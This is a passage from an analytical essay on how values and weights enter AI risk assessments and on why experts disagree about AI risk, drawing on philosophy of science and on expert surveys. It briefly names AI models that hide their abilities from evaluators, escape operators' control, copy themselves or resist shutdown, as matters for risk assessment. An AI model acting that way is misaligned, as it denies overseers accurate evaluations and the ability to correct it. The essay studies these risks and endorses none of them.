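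The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to apply criteria for accepting risk, leave a safety margin and give their reasons for going ahead with a release. The margin should allow for tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, later improvements in those abilities and safeguards that users get around. Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks often lacked such margins. Unlike the aviation rules, the code appears to let each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

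Companies should also report safety margins separately from their risk estimates. Suppose a company will accept a 1% chance of some harm and uses a fivefold margin, so it releases a model only if it estimates the chance is below 0.2%. The company should publish all three numbers. If it multiplies its estimate by five and publishes only the result, readers cannot separate what it believes from how cautious it chose to be.

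Companies also rarely explain how they judge a model's risks as a whole. They could refuse to release a model if any single risk is unacceptable, or they could let a reduction in one risk compensate for an increase in another, as some traditional standards allow. Under the second rule, better protection against cyberattacks could justify more discrimination. Defenders of the value-free ideal want elected governments to make this kind of trade-off.

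Independent researchers sometimes separate estimates of risk more clearly from judgements about how much risk is acceptable. Readers of the survey by Saeri and colleagues can reject the argument that a 10% chance of catastrophe is intolerable and still use the experts' probabilities, although the severity scale behind those probabilities also contains value judgements. The international panels leave governments to decide what level of risk is acceptable, as their neutrality rules suggest they would. Where governments have not set a level, the decision falls to unelected companies.

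## The case for publishing the values and weights

Even a panel that leaves every decision to governments has to choose which harms to study, how to define them and which models to use. Supporters of value disclosure want assessors to state the values behind such choices, including any weights. Readers could then judge whether the conclusion still holds under other values.

### The argument of Elliott and Resnik

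Elliott and Resnik made this case in *Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values* (2014), after a public dispute over endocrine disruptors. The year before, 18 journal editors had accused the European Commission of planning to regulate these chemicals in defiance of basic toxicology. The editors expected the Commission to assume that harm in laboratory animals is relevant to people unless evidence suggests otherwise, and that no dose is low enough to be safe. A group of 41 scientists replied that the editors were blurring the border between science and politics.

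Elliott and Resnik point out that the 41 scientists also made a value judgement when they defended using animal evidence as the only workable approach. Waiting for human studies would prevent false alarms, but it would leave people exposed in the meantime, and the studies could miss diseases that are rare or slow to develop. Toxicology can't settle which mistake is worse. Neither can the appeal to "sound science" in another editorial, because the phrase doesn't specify how much evidence a policy needs.

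Elliott and Resnik conclude that both sides should have stated the judgement, since neither could avoid it. They also want scientists to publish their data, describe the plausible interpretations and how common each is among researchers, and explain which policies each interpretation would support. They expect this openness to help public trust, and researchers have since tested that prediction in experiments.

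Schwartz agreed in *Policy and the Transparency of Values in Science* (2014) that different decisions call for different standards, but stressed that the evidence itself stays the same. An anecdote is weak evidence whoever uses it. Elliott and Resnik accepted this in *Transparency of Values in Science* (2014) and added that scientists still have to interpret and weigh the evidence. AI panels could apply this exchange by reporting the strength of the evidence separately from the strength they required. In the weapons test example, the cautious assessor would publish both the 15% estimate and the 10% threshold.

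Elliott's 2019 article for the European Food Safety Authority presents disclosure as one part of a "value-management ideal". Under this ideal, scientists should be open about value-laden judgements, make them in line with widely shared ethical and social priorities, and consult the people affected. Openness is partly a safeguard in case the other two principles fall short. Some people will always dislike how scientists made a judgement, but if they can see what it was, they can try a different analysis.

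Elliott admits that disclosure often achieves less than this. At best, readers learn how the results would have differed under other judgements, and at worst only that they might have differed, which is true of every ranking and gives a minister nothing to act on. Readers who disagree with how analysts weighted the data can recalculate the results, but those who disagree with which data the analysts collected usually need a new study, so publishing weights can't help with a harm that nobody scored.

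### Values and interests

A declaration of interests covers an assessor's shares, employer and funding, and sometimes political or professional allegiances, while value disclosure covers what the assessor treated as important. Elliott and Resnik want both, and the dispute over endocrine disruptors illustrates why one can't replace the other.

An investigation found that 17 of the 18 editors had ties to regulated industries. One of them called it "very stupid" to think such ties had influenced his opinion. Elliott and Resnik cite psychological research suggesting that financial interests can sway even people who are trying to be objective. The ties were a good reason to check the editors' reasoning. But nobody could work out from a list of employers how much evidence of harm the editors wanted before regulating, or what would follow from a lower standard.

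*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* discloses competing interests and value judgements separately. The core researchers declare no competing interests and note that some of the experts may work for organisations with a stake in AI. They also describe their severity scale, which shows how they weighed one kind of harm against another. Tucker and colleagues likewise ask the UN panel for each disclosure separately.

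### What assessors can publish

Elliott (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Transparency in Science*, points out that scientists can be open about many things, for many reasons and for many audiences. For policymakers who read AI risk assessments, these forms seem the most useful:

| Form of disclosure | Example | What readers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Table of weights | Physical harm 0.7, political harm 0.3 | How the assessors traded one harm against another |
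| Several value profiles | X comes first if physical harm matters most, Y if both matter equally | Who should reject the published ranking |
| Reversal point | Y overtakes X if physical harm has a weight below 0.52 | How easily the ranking could change |
| Standard of proof | We warn of a danger if its probability is above 10% | How cautious a warning is |
| Reasons for the scope | We left out copyright because another body covers it | Whether the assessors thought an omitted harm was minor |
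| Signed dissent | Two members would put Y first because they give more weight to elections | Whether members who agree on the facts differ over values |

Assessors can show the effect of different value profiles by publishing subtotals. For *Drug harms in the UK*, a 2010 study, a committee of specialists scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria and reported harm to users separately from harm to others. Crack cocaine came first for harm to users, with 37 points. Alcohol came first for harm to others, with 46 points against crack's 17, and also came first overall. A minister who thinks the law should protect people only from one another can use only the figures for harm to others. The committee's weights still affect each subtotal, so the minister avoids only some of its value judgements.

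Readers can also adjust weights themselves. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, built a public website that rates 18 AI models on four risks from the European Union's code of practice. They combine a model's safety score s with its capability c, both out of 100, as

s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w.

The user sets w with a slider. At 0, only the safety tests count, and at 1, only capability counts, with more capable models scoring worse. For example, when w is 0, a model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 70 beats one with scores of 60 and 40, by 80 to 60. The second model scores 60 at every setting and takes the lead once w passes about 0.29.

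The slider leaves other choices fixed, such as which 19 benchmarks to include. Of 21 people who tried the website, 20 said they understood what the score represented, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

A stated standard of proof could have prevented some confusion in June 1988, when the climate scientist James Hansen told the US Congress that the greenhouse effect was already warming the planet. As Elliott recounts, many of Hansen's colleagues were not ready to say so, and one feared that policy could suffer if the next ten years brought no further warming. Much of their disagreement was about how sure a scientist should be before speaking up, although it appeared to be about the climate.

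It also matters where assessors put such statements. Metzen (2025), in *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency*, distinguishes between making information available, explaining it so that the audience can use it, and answering for it when people object. A panel that puts its weights in a technical annex has only made them available. Explaining them would mean telling readers of the summary how they affect the ranking, and answering for them would mean responding to governments that disagree.

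### The reversal point for risks X and Y

A reversal point probably gives a busy minister the most information in the fewest words. In the earlier example, risk X scored 80 for physical harm and 20 for political harm, while risk Y scored 30 and 75. If physical harm has a weight of w, political harm has a weight of 1 − w, and the totals are

X: 80w + 20(1 − w) = 20 + 60w

Y: 30w + 75(1 − w) = 75 − 45w.

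X is 50 points ahead on physical harm and Y is 55 points ahead on political harm, so X leads only if a point of physical harm counts for more than 55/50, or 1.1, points of political harm. If w is the weight on physical harm, the totals are equal when 105w = 55, so X leads only when w is above about 0.52.

The panel could disclose this in one sentence: "We rank X above Y because we gave physical harm 70% of the weight; below about 52%, Y would come first." A minister who considers the two harms equally important would know that the panel's ranking doesn't reflect their values. A minister who would give physical harm between 60% and 90% could accept the ranking without choosing an exact figure.

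The reversal point also helps separate disputes about values from disputes about facts. If X's score for physical harm could be anywhere from 70 to 90, the reversal point could range from 0.58 down to 0.48. The panel should then report that X leads at any weight above 0.58 and Y at any weight below 0.48. Between those figures, the order depends on the evidence, and a better study of X might settle it.

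With three harms, a single number is no longer enough. Suppose X scores 10 and Y scores 40 for loss of privacy, and physical harm has half the weight. X leads if the other half is split evenly between political harm and privacy, but Y leads if political harm gets all of it. Results for a few contrasting value profiles would then be easier to follow than a formula.

### Plural and conditional advice

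In *Keep it complex*, Stirling (2010) argues that experts should stop negotiating a single answer when the evidence supports several. Their advice should be plural and conditional, presenting the reasonable alternatives even-handedly and linking each to the assumptions and values behind it. For example, an AI panel might advise governments to start with X if they mainly want to prevent deaths and with Y if they mainly want to protect elections.

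Metzen discusses the similar case of a city manager preparing for floods. Experts could give the manager two projections. One would include the worst cases and support expensive defences that may prove unnecessary. The other would cover only more plausible floods and support cheaper defences. The manager, not the experts, would decide how much protection to buy.

Stirling's best evidence that single answers can mislead comes from 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave tiny ranges of uncertainty or none, yet results across the studies differed by many orders of magnitude and could justify almost any ranking of the technologies. An official who read only one study could easily have thought the question was settled.

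In 1999, Stirling and colleagues used a technique called multicriteria mapping to study leading science advisers' views on genetically modified crops. Like multi-criteria analysis, it uses scores and weights, but its purpose is to show how rankings depend on the way each person frames the options. Civil servants told Stirling the results would be "absolutely no use" for making policy, but the responsible minister, Mo Mowlam, welcomed them. This was a single meeting, as recalled by an advocate of the method, but it suggests that officials may underestimate how much complexity ministers can handle.

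Signed dissents are a simple way to give plural advice. The Bank of England committee that sets interest rates publishes its members' contrasting recommendations and explains why they differ, and Stirling asks why science advice doesn't normally work this way. One reason may be that the committee has an easier task, because the government sets its inflation target and members can argue mostly about how to meet it. Members of an AI panel may disagree about the goal itself, which makes signed dissents harder for them to write but also more informative.

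### Mapping policy pathways

Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, extend this approach from rankings to whole policies. They compare experts to mapmakers who chart several routes, with the consequences and value assumptions of each, and leave politicians to choose one. They asked how an assessment can be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The UN's AI panel has promised assessments of this kind.

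Their central claim is that governments can't set their goals first and then ask experts for the best means, because the side effects of the means may change people's minds about the goals. For example, a government might aim to keep global warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible and find that this requires a lot of bioenergy. Growing the crops could raise food prices, and the change in land use could increase emissions. The government would then also have to consider food security, and might reconsider the 2°C goal.

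This complicates MacGillivray's proposal that society's values should enter through a formal decision analysis. Ministers who want to prevent AI-assisted attacks may not know how much they value privacy until they learn that one safeguard is to monitor everyone's chatbot conversations. A decision analysis can accommodate this, but only if ministers see the consequences, revise their weights and run it again.

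Edenhofer and Kowarsch want researchers and affected groups to define the problem together. Researchers would then explore several pathways, the public would debate them, and politicians would decide. Afterwards, researchers would study the results. The IPCC's working group on limiting climate change partly followed this approach in 2014, when it examined the implications of different levels of ambition instead of recommending one.

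Whoever selects the pathways has a lot of influence. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". They would therefore involve policymakers and other groups in the selection and include pathways that reflect opposing values. They expect resistance from governments that don't want their policies evaluated, and they accept that the work would be slow. This is a bigger problem for AI than for climate, because new models could make a large map of pathways obsolete before researchers finish it. Comparing two or three responses to a single risk would be more realistic.

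### Practical objections

Experts may not know their own weights, because values can influence people subconsciously, as Elliott and Resnik themselves stress. But assessors can often infer the weights from an expert's choices. Suppose a third risk, Z, scores 90 for physical harm and 0 for political harm. An expert who accepts all the scores and ranks X first, Y second and Z third must be giving physical harm a weight between about 0.52 and 0.56, even if they have never thought about it. The expert may also find it easier to say whether their weight is above or below the reversal point than to name a figure.

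Outsiders can also help uncover assumptions. Elliott describes a joint project by American government agencies and university researchers on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics. Many academic studies had suggested that low doses were harmful, but most industry-funded studies had not, and the project aimed to find out why.

Panel members may also choose different weights, and averaging them can mislead. Suppose 25 members of a 40-member panel give physical harm a weight of 0.4 and the other 15 give it 0.8. The average is 0.55, which puts X first, although the 25 would put Y first. Reporting how many members fall on each side of the reversal point would be more informative. The panel could do this anonymously, which may matter to members who fear retaliation. Stirling writes that the minutes of a British scientific review of genetically modified crops in 2003 recorded covert attempts to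 damage his career.

Other choices are hard to express as numbers. *AI Harmonics* (2025) partly solves this with a method of ranking AI harms that needs only an order of severity. Its illustrative list ranks harm to artists and content creators as the least severe and harm to the general public as the most severe, and users can rearrange it. People may find it easier to agree on an order than on weights, but an order may not determine the result. A panel that declared only that physical harm matters more than political harm would be committed to giving physical harm a weight above 0.5, and Y still leads when that weight is between 0.5 and 0.52. With other scores, that range could be much wider.

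Definitions have no weights, but assessors can report results under more than one definition. For example, a panel could count every incident in which an AI system escaped its operators' control, even briefly, and then only those in which regaining control was extremely costly or impossible.

The hardest objection to answer is that a full list of value judgements would be too long to use. Elliott accepts that nobody could disclose them all. Assessors could instead list only the judgements that could change the conclusion. *Mitigating epistemic risk*, a blog post about a paper by the philosopher Gabriele Contessa, notes that the evidence is sometimes so overwhelming that any plausible values would lead to the same answer. But deciding that the evidence is that strong is another judgement that could be wrong, and assessors can't keep checking such judgements indefinitely.

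Judgements that look harmless separately may also matter in combination. Contessa calls one version of this problem a "precautionary cascade", in which each person in a chain silently errs on the side of caution and the result is far more cautious than any of them would endorse. If five analysts in turn each raise an estimate by 30%, a 4% chance of danger becomes about 15%. No single increase would lift the 4% estimate above a 10% threshold, so an assessor who checked them one at a time might leave all five off the list. Assessors should therefore recalculate the result with all the adjustments removed before deciding which to omit.

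## The cases for public weights and against disclosure

Some philosophers think that disclosure leaves the main problem unsolved, because a panel that publishes its weights is still using its own. They think experts should instead take their weights from the public or its representatives. Others think disclosure can do harm, because readers may misunderstand an honest statement of values or experts may adopt whatever judgements are easiest to defend.

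### The case for democratic values

Schroeder's *Democratic Values* (2021) asks when people outside science can reasonably act on a scientific result. The traditional answer is that they can rely on science because it deals with facts, not values. Schroeder rejects this and cites the 1996 Global Burden of Disease study, which compared how much health people lose to different conditions. The study prominently reported that psychiatric conditions caused 10.5% of the world's disease burden. The researchers had given extra weight to health lost in the middle years of life and less weight to losses further in the future. Without those two choices, the share fell to 5.6%.

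The researchers published this recalculation and acknowledged that both choices were value judgements. They still presented the finding without qualification, and Schroeder knew of nobody who had pointed this out before. Disclosing the choices deep in a long report evidently did little to inform people who cited the headline finding.

Schroeder argues that disclosure supports trust only if readers can work out how a value affected the result and what the result would have been under a different one. They can do this for a simple choice, such as whether to count a non-consensual kiss as sexual assault. But Schroeder found more than ten value choices that mattered in the disease study, and few non-experts could work out how they interact. For readers who can't, a list of values is only a warning, and it is rational to trust the study less after reading the list.

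Readers could instead look for scientists who share their values. Schroeder doubts that many people have the time, and worries that each political side would end up with its own science. Environmentalists and industrialists could then dismiss each other's findings as the product of different values, even when the real cause of their disagreement was bad research.

Schroeder proposes that scientists base their headline results on democratic values, roughly those of the public or its representatives. They could report results based on other values, including their own, in an appendix. Two competent teams studying the same question in the same country should then reach about the same headline result, whatever their politics. People in the minority would at least have had their values counted, as in an election.

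The argument for public weights is less convincing for private decisions. Schroeder imagines Sally, who is unusually cautious about her health. If a study based on the public's tolerance for risk finds a pesticide safe, Sally should accept that the government may permit it, but she can reasonably refuse to use it in her own garden. The problem is minor for AI risk assessments written mainly for governments.

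Schroeder's exemption for the choice of research topic is a more serious limit. The decision to drop copyright and privacy from the Safety Report mattered more than any weight, but the rule might not cover it.

The best reply to Schroeder is that democratic weights also depend on disclosure. Schroeder admits that the public has no reason yet to assume scientists use democratic values, and hopes the profession would enforce a rule requiring them to. Outsiders could check whether a panel had followed that rule only if the panel published its weights. Complexity is also less of an obstacle for ministers than for the general public, because ministers have staff who can redo the calculation. Schroeder accepts that democratic weights and disclosure are compatible, so the disagreement is over which weights should produce the headline result.

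### How much public input a body needs

Consulting the public is expensive, and some expert bodies need it more than others. Fjørtoft (2023), in *Inductive Risk and the Legitimacy of Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, proposes that unelected bodies such as regulators and central banks need more democratic input the more likely they are to be wrong and the more harm their errors would do.

Fjørtoft places agencies at the low end if they rely on well-established science and decide narrow questions. These agencies may need only to be open about their value judgements. Central banks probably belong in the middle. The usual case for their independence assumes that keeping inflation very low does not reduce employment in the long run. If that is wrong, a target of zero inflation could put 2.3 million Americans out of work, according to one estimate Fjørtoft cites. Frontex, the European Union's border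 agency, is at the high end. Its assessments of migration are very uncertain and can lead to direct action at the border.

Fjørtoft would still have experts judge the evidence, rather than have the public vote on facts. The experts would use the public's values only to decide which errors are worse, which is the indirect role that Douglas allows values to play.

An international AI panel deals with great uncertainty and possible catastrophes, which suggests that it needs a lot of public input. But Fjørtoft notes that a body with only advisory power can do less damage than one that makes decisions, so a panel that informs governments probably needs closer to a moderate amount. Fjørtoft writes about public institutions, but by the same reasoning, a company that decides for itself whether a model is safe to release would need more public input than the panel, because it faces the same uncertainty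 and its decision is often final.

The test doesn't specify how much risk is too much or exactly how a body should collect the public's values. It also depends on judging how bad an error would be, so people with different values could disagree about where a panel belongs. Fjørtoft answers a similar objection by saying that the test is for analysing institutions and that officials shouldn't apply it mechanically.

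### Drawing weights from the public

Schroeder suggests several sources for democratic values, including opinion surveys, referendums and citizens' panels. Surveys are the quickest, and researchers already have plenty of data on some questions, such as how much people value future benefits compared with present ones. A legislature could also write weights into an agency's mandate, which would make elected politicians responsible for them.

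Citizens' panels take longer but give people a chance to learn about the subject. Cairns describes the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk's idea of a "science court", in which experts argue opposing positions before a representative group of citizens. The citizens question the experts, deliberate and choose an outcome. Britain consulted citizens' panels about nuclear waste in the 2000s.

In an AI assessment, a citizens' panel could set the weights for risks X and Y from the earlier example while experts supplied the scores. After learning what the scores stand for, each citizen would say how many points of political harm are as bad as one point of physical harm. If the median answer were 1.5, physical harm would get a weight of 1.5/(1.5 + 1), or 0.6, and X would rank above Y, with 56 points to 48. If the median answer were 1, both weights would be 0.5 and Y would rank above X, with 52.5 points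 to 50.

Organisers may need to correct or discard some of the citizens' answers. Schroeder would "launder" values that rest on factual mistakes and "filter" out those that conflict with democracy, such as racist ones. Suppose some citizens gave political harm little weight because they believed AI couldn't imitate a candidate's voice. The organisers could play them a convincing fake and ask again. But they would discard an answer that treated deaths in one ethnic group as less important than others. Schroeder adds that democratic principles may sometimes require giving extra weight to the values of groups that the majority has long excluded.

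These corrections give the organisers considerable power. It is easy to agree on removing racism, but much harder to say whether someone who cares little about privacy is mistaken or has different priorities. In *The Limits of Democratizing Science*, Schroeder asks whether scientists who consult the public may veto values they find morally unacceptable. If organisers can veto too freely, the weights will again reflect their own values instead of the public's.

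Schroeder thinks scientific societies, rather than individual research teams, should usually find out what the public values. This would save effort and let different studies use the same weights. Organisers could also test fairly easily whether the weights are reliable, by running two citizens' panels with separate random samples and the same evidence. If one panel gave physical harm a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.45, the ranking of X and Y would depend on who was sampled.

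### Whose public an international panel should use

Schroeder leaves international work as an unsolved problem. Suppose an AI panel serves three countries. Country A has 1 billion people, who would typically give physical harm a weight of 0.4. Countries B and C have 100 million people each, who would typically give it 0.7. Counting every person equally gives an average of 0.45, which ranks Y first, while counting every country equally gives 0.6, which ranks X first. No survey can show which method is right, and neither average matches the typical view in any of the three countries.

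Governments could decide the weights instead, but some don't represent their publics well, and powerful countries have more influence. Cairns considers whether the World Health Organization's assembly, with representatives of 194 member states, could have served as a citizens' jury on the definition of a pandemic. However, weaker states may be unwilling to oppose powerful neighbours, creditors or trading partners. Following majority opinion would avoid some of this pressure but could leave minorities with no influence.

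Cairns suggests limiting the public's role. A democratic process could set scientific definitions, and experts could then apply them without consulting anyone about each case, as legislators write laws and jurors apply them. Governments could agree in advance on what counts as loss of control of AI, and perhaps on which harms belong at the same level of a severity scale.

This seems the most practical form of public weighting for an international panel. The UN General Assembly has already done something similar by limiting its panel to non-military AI, but governments could use the same power to exclude subjects that embarrass them. The proposal would also leave experts to decide how much evidence a warning needs, so the two assessors in the weapons test example could share a definition of danger and still publish opposite conclusions.

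When publics in different countries disagree, a panel could report that Y comes first under the weights typical of country A, and X under those of B and C. Schroeder allows for two sets of democratic values when opinion within a country splits into two camps. An international panel that reported results by country would lose the single main result that makes the proposal attractive, but it would not have to treat the world as one public.

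### The risk that readers misunderstand honest statements

In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), John opposes a general duty of disclosure and denies that scientists have any "basic obligation" to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. Schroeder reads this as meaning that openness is valuable only when it has good effects, which it may not have. John uses climate science to argue that demanding openness can be dangerous.

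Intemann (2024) sets out the argument in detail in *Value transparency and promoting warranted trust in science communication*. Most people can't check scientists' work, so they rely on it when they believe scientific institutions enforce good standards. Many wrongly believe that keeping values out is one of those standards.

Suppose an AI panel announces that it gave physical harm 70% of the weight. This is useful to someone who knows that every combined ranking needs weights, but someone who thinks proper science has no values may conclude that the panel is biased and reject even the findings that didn't depend on the weights. John accepts that education could correct this false picture of science but thinks it would take too long for urgent problems such as climate change.

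Openness has sometimes reduced trust. According to Social Science Space's *There is a cost to being honest about science* (2025), Americans trusted doctors less after a disclosure law exposed doctors' ties to drug companies, because many people think doctors should never have such ties. Some members of the public were also alarmed in 2009, when hackers leaked thousands of emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia. Neither case closely resembles publishing weights, since one involved financial interests and the other a theft. *Lying increases trust in science* argues more broadly that openness raises trust when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad. As a remedy, it proposes correcting the public's idealised view of science.

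John proposes an alternative standard, that scientists avoid "wishful speaking". Schroeder describes other work in which John recommends that scientists endorse only claims they are highly certain of. This would protect readers with different values, but Schroeder objects that it doesn't help scientists choose definitions and makes it hard to report that a substance is 90% likely to cause cancer. An AI panel would have the same difficulty reporting a 15% chance that a model helps novices build weapons.

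Critics consider John's position paternalistic. Moore (2018) recalls a 1961 survey in which about 90% of American doctors said they would choose not to tell patients they had cancer, partly because they feared, without evidence, that patients would kill themselves. Experts can be badly wrong about how people will react to the truth. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, reads John as permitting experts to lie to sustain trust, and rejects that view.

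The best reply is Intemann's, that the aim should be warranted trust. People have this when they have good reason to think that experts are competent, reliable, honest and well-intentioned. Hiding values may preserve trust, but for the wrong reasons. It also leaves in place the false picture of science, which does damage even where values aren't involved. For example, some sceptics reject climate models because of errors in short-term predictions that the models were never meant to make.

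People may also notice the values even if experts don't disclose them. Intemann points out that during the COVID-19 pandemic, many could see that official advice put public health ahead of their income or their children's education. Experts who had seemed to deny making such trade-offs could then look dishonest. This is a particular danger for AI panels, since critics are already looking for hidden interests.

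Intemann asks experts to disclose only the judgements that could reasonably affect what their readers do, to explain how science works, and to rely on values that are widely shared or come from a democratic process. This would also meet much of Schroeder's objection. A minister with good advisers is less likely than the general public to misunderstand a published weight, but political opponents could still use it to discredit the whole assessment.

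Researchers can test the factual part of John's argument. Kovaka (2019), in *Climate change denial and beliefs about science*, suggests that misconceptions about science combine with partisan bias to produce climate denial, and proposes ways to test this. For AI, researchers could first ask people whether they think science should be free of values, then show them a risk ranking with or without its weights. John would expect the weights to reduce trust mainly among those who said yes. A third version could briefly explain why every combined ranking needs weights, which would test whether education takes too long. Experiments on trust have begun to examine related questions, but they can't determine whether hiding the weights would be right if it worked.

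### The pressure to give reasons outsiders can follow

Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022), worries about how disclosure affects experts. Many of their reasons depend on training and experience that outsiders lack. If experts have to justify themselves to the public, they will feel pressure to use reasons the public can follow, even when those aren't the best ones.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill had argued that this pressure leads experts to invent public explanations for decisions they made on other grounds. Nguyen thinks it can do further damage by leading experts to rule out any option they can't defend in public, or to gradually adopt the public reasons as their own and lose sight of what they used to care about.

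For more than a century, engineers at the US Army Corps of Engineers, which plans large public works, weighed different considerations in words, without cost-benefit analysis. After members of Congress repeatedly accused the Corps of favouring projects in particular places, it began to produce cost-benefit analyses, which outsiders could audit more easily. The analyses tended to neglect anything without a price. Nguyen takes the case from the historian Theodore Porter.

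American reports rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking partly by counting arrests and convictions. A country that prevented trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, which could lower its rating.

A panel of AI risk experts could make a similar mistake. Its members would find it easier to defend a high weight for deaths than for the gradual loss of people's ability to tell what is true. They might lower the second weight to avoid awkward questions, even though their view of the harm hadn't changed.

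Nguyen's own limits on the argument are the best reply to it. The argument is strongest where experts understand a value better than the public does, as arts specialists may understand artistic merit, and weaker where the values belong to other people. Nguyen gives the example of COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes and generates sentencing recommendations. Socioeconomic data make such predictions more accurate but can also lead to longer sentences for poorer people. Machine-learning experts know how to build different ideas of fairness into an algorithm but have no special authority to choose between them, so Nguyen considers transparency particularly justified in such cases.

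The same is true of weights in an AI risk assessment, because knowing how a model works doesn't qualify anyone to say how much privacy a life is worth. Nguyen's argument applies better to the scores. An experienced evaluator may suspect that a model is concealing its abilities before they can prove it, and might have to leave that suspicion out of the assessment if any reader had to be able to check the reasons. A panel could publish reasons for its weights while allowing more professional judgement in the scores. Other specialists could review those scores, though Nguyen points out that the public would then have to trust the reviewers.

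Nguyen also accepts that transparency exposes bias and corruption, and that close scrutiny may be necessary when the stakes are high and people have good reason to suspect either. Given the possible harms from AI and the disputes over panel members' interests, this is a strong argument for scrutinising AI panels despite the drawbacks.

Researchers could measure some of those drawbacks with an experiment. They could ask AI experts to weight several harms, after telling a randomly chosen half that legislators would publish their weights and question them about their choices. If Nguyen is right, that half should give more weight than the others to deaths and financial losses, which are easy to count. The researchers could then ask the same experts in confidence which weights they believed were right. This would help distinguish experts who had hidden their views from those who had changed them.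 The experiment could not determine which weights were better.

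## Do experts disagree about AI risk over facts or over values?

Publishing weights would help most if experts rank AI risks differently because they care about different harms. If they mainly disagree about what is likely to happen, their weights will be similar and the dispute will continue. Researchers have studied these disagreements through interviews, surveys and forecasting exercises, but have usually asked for probabilities or opinions, not weights.

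### Arguments on a podcast

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to sort factual disagreements from moral ones in Lex Fridman podcast interviews. They had several language models break each guest's argument into premises and label each one as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. The models then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for premises on which they contradicted each other.

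On existential risk, about two-thirds of the root disagreements concerned causes or forecasts, and only 11% concerned values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a failure.

Values accounted for 7% of the root disagreements about jobs but about a third of those about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, argued that chatbots can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman objected in a separate interview that real human interaction is preferable, which could be true even if chatbots do reduce loneliness.

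This is good evidence that the debate about extinction is mostly factual, at least among podcast guests. It is weaker evidence about how people rank risks. Koçak and colleagues counted disputed premises without measuring how much each one affected the conclusion, so one moral disagreement could matter more than five factual ones. They also analysed each debate separately. Two guests who agree that extinction is unacceptable may still disagree about whether a 1% chance of it should take priority over nearly certain job losses, and weights would reveal this disagreement.

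### The 2025 survey of AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

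The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field found two clusters of views. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophic risks. Most of these statements are about how AI will behave, so the two groups seem to disagree more about predictions than about values.

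The division was not complete. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, since someone can take a danger seriously and still think other people exaggerate it.

Field also asked respondents how familiar they were with AI safety concepts. Only 21% knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Respondents who knew more about it were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Field also asked about scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Among respondents familiar with it, 15%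 agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it.

Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain scepticism better than fundamental disagreement does. The evidence for this is weak. A correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so the worry may come first. An earlier survey of machine-learning researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), also linked familiarity with AI safety to support for prioritising it, but it can't show which came first either.

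Field's survey included a small experiment in which respondents read one of four randomly assigned texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article, and then rated the statements again. Their views barely changed, and the differences between the texts' effects were not statistically significant. This result doesn't support Field's explanation, but it doesn't refute it either, because reading a short passage is a weak substitute for learning a subject.

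The survey can't separate facts from values because respondents weren't asked for probabilities or weights. When asked when humanity should build artificial general intelligence, those who answered "never" were much more doubtful about the off switch than those who answered "soon". Someone might choose "never" because they expect disaster or because they care little about the benefits. The statement closest to a pure value judgement was that some AI systems may deserve moral concern. Field reports that agreement with it was only weakly related to the respondents' other beliefs.

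### Concerned and sceptical forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a 2023 attempt to find the source of the disagreement through discussion. For eight weeks, 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics read background material, debated online and made forecasts. The concerned group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record, and the other two were specialists.

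| Median forecast | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

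The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and change the most minds. One strong candidate was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the institute expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. Misunderstanding does not explain much of the rest, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

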